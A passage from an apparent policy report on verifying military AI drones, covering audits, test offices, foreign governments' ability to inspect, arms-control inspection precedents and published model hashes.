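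| Public summary | No | Yes, with redactions | No |
| Expiry date | No | Yes | No |

GAO's ideas and those of Brundage and colleagues would work well together. A test office could apply the audit methods to weapons, but it would also need secure staffing to protect it from its own minister. The companies' auditors might produce useful evidence about the models inside military systems, but a buyer would still have to test the complete weapon.

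### What another government could check

A foreign government buying the drone can insist on seeing the supplier's logs, compare hashes, and run the recogniser on pictures of its own country. If the seller refuses to provide a copy for testing, the buyer can go to another seller, if one exists.

A government that may face the drone in war, or whose citizens live where it flies, can check far less. It can read the other state's laws, budgets and public summaries, and see whether a test office exists and has staff, but it cannot see the raw results, the discarded test runs or the software on each aircraft.

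Nuclear inspectors had physical evidence, such as the neutron measurements that let them distinguish missile types under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Inspections may not happen even when a treaty allows them. No state has used the "challenge inspections" in the chemical weapons treaty, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and the biological weapons treaty has no formal verification.

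States also fear that an inspector will learn too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who see the conflict between openness and military secrecy as a primary cause of failed arms control. Sealed hardware might ease that conflict by proving which model a state had tested without revealing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that matching a tested model to a deployed one in this way was one to four years away. It placed "very little confidence" in a state's own unchecked test reports.

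A published hash could still help after an accident. If the drone killed civilians across a border, its owner could show the neighbouring government a file that matched the hash published before the war, and let that government's experts test the file. But the neighbour would have to trust that the drone was running the same file that day.
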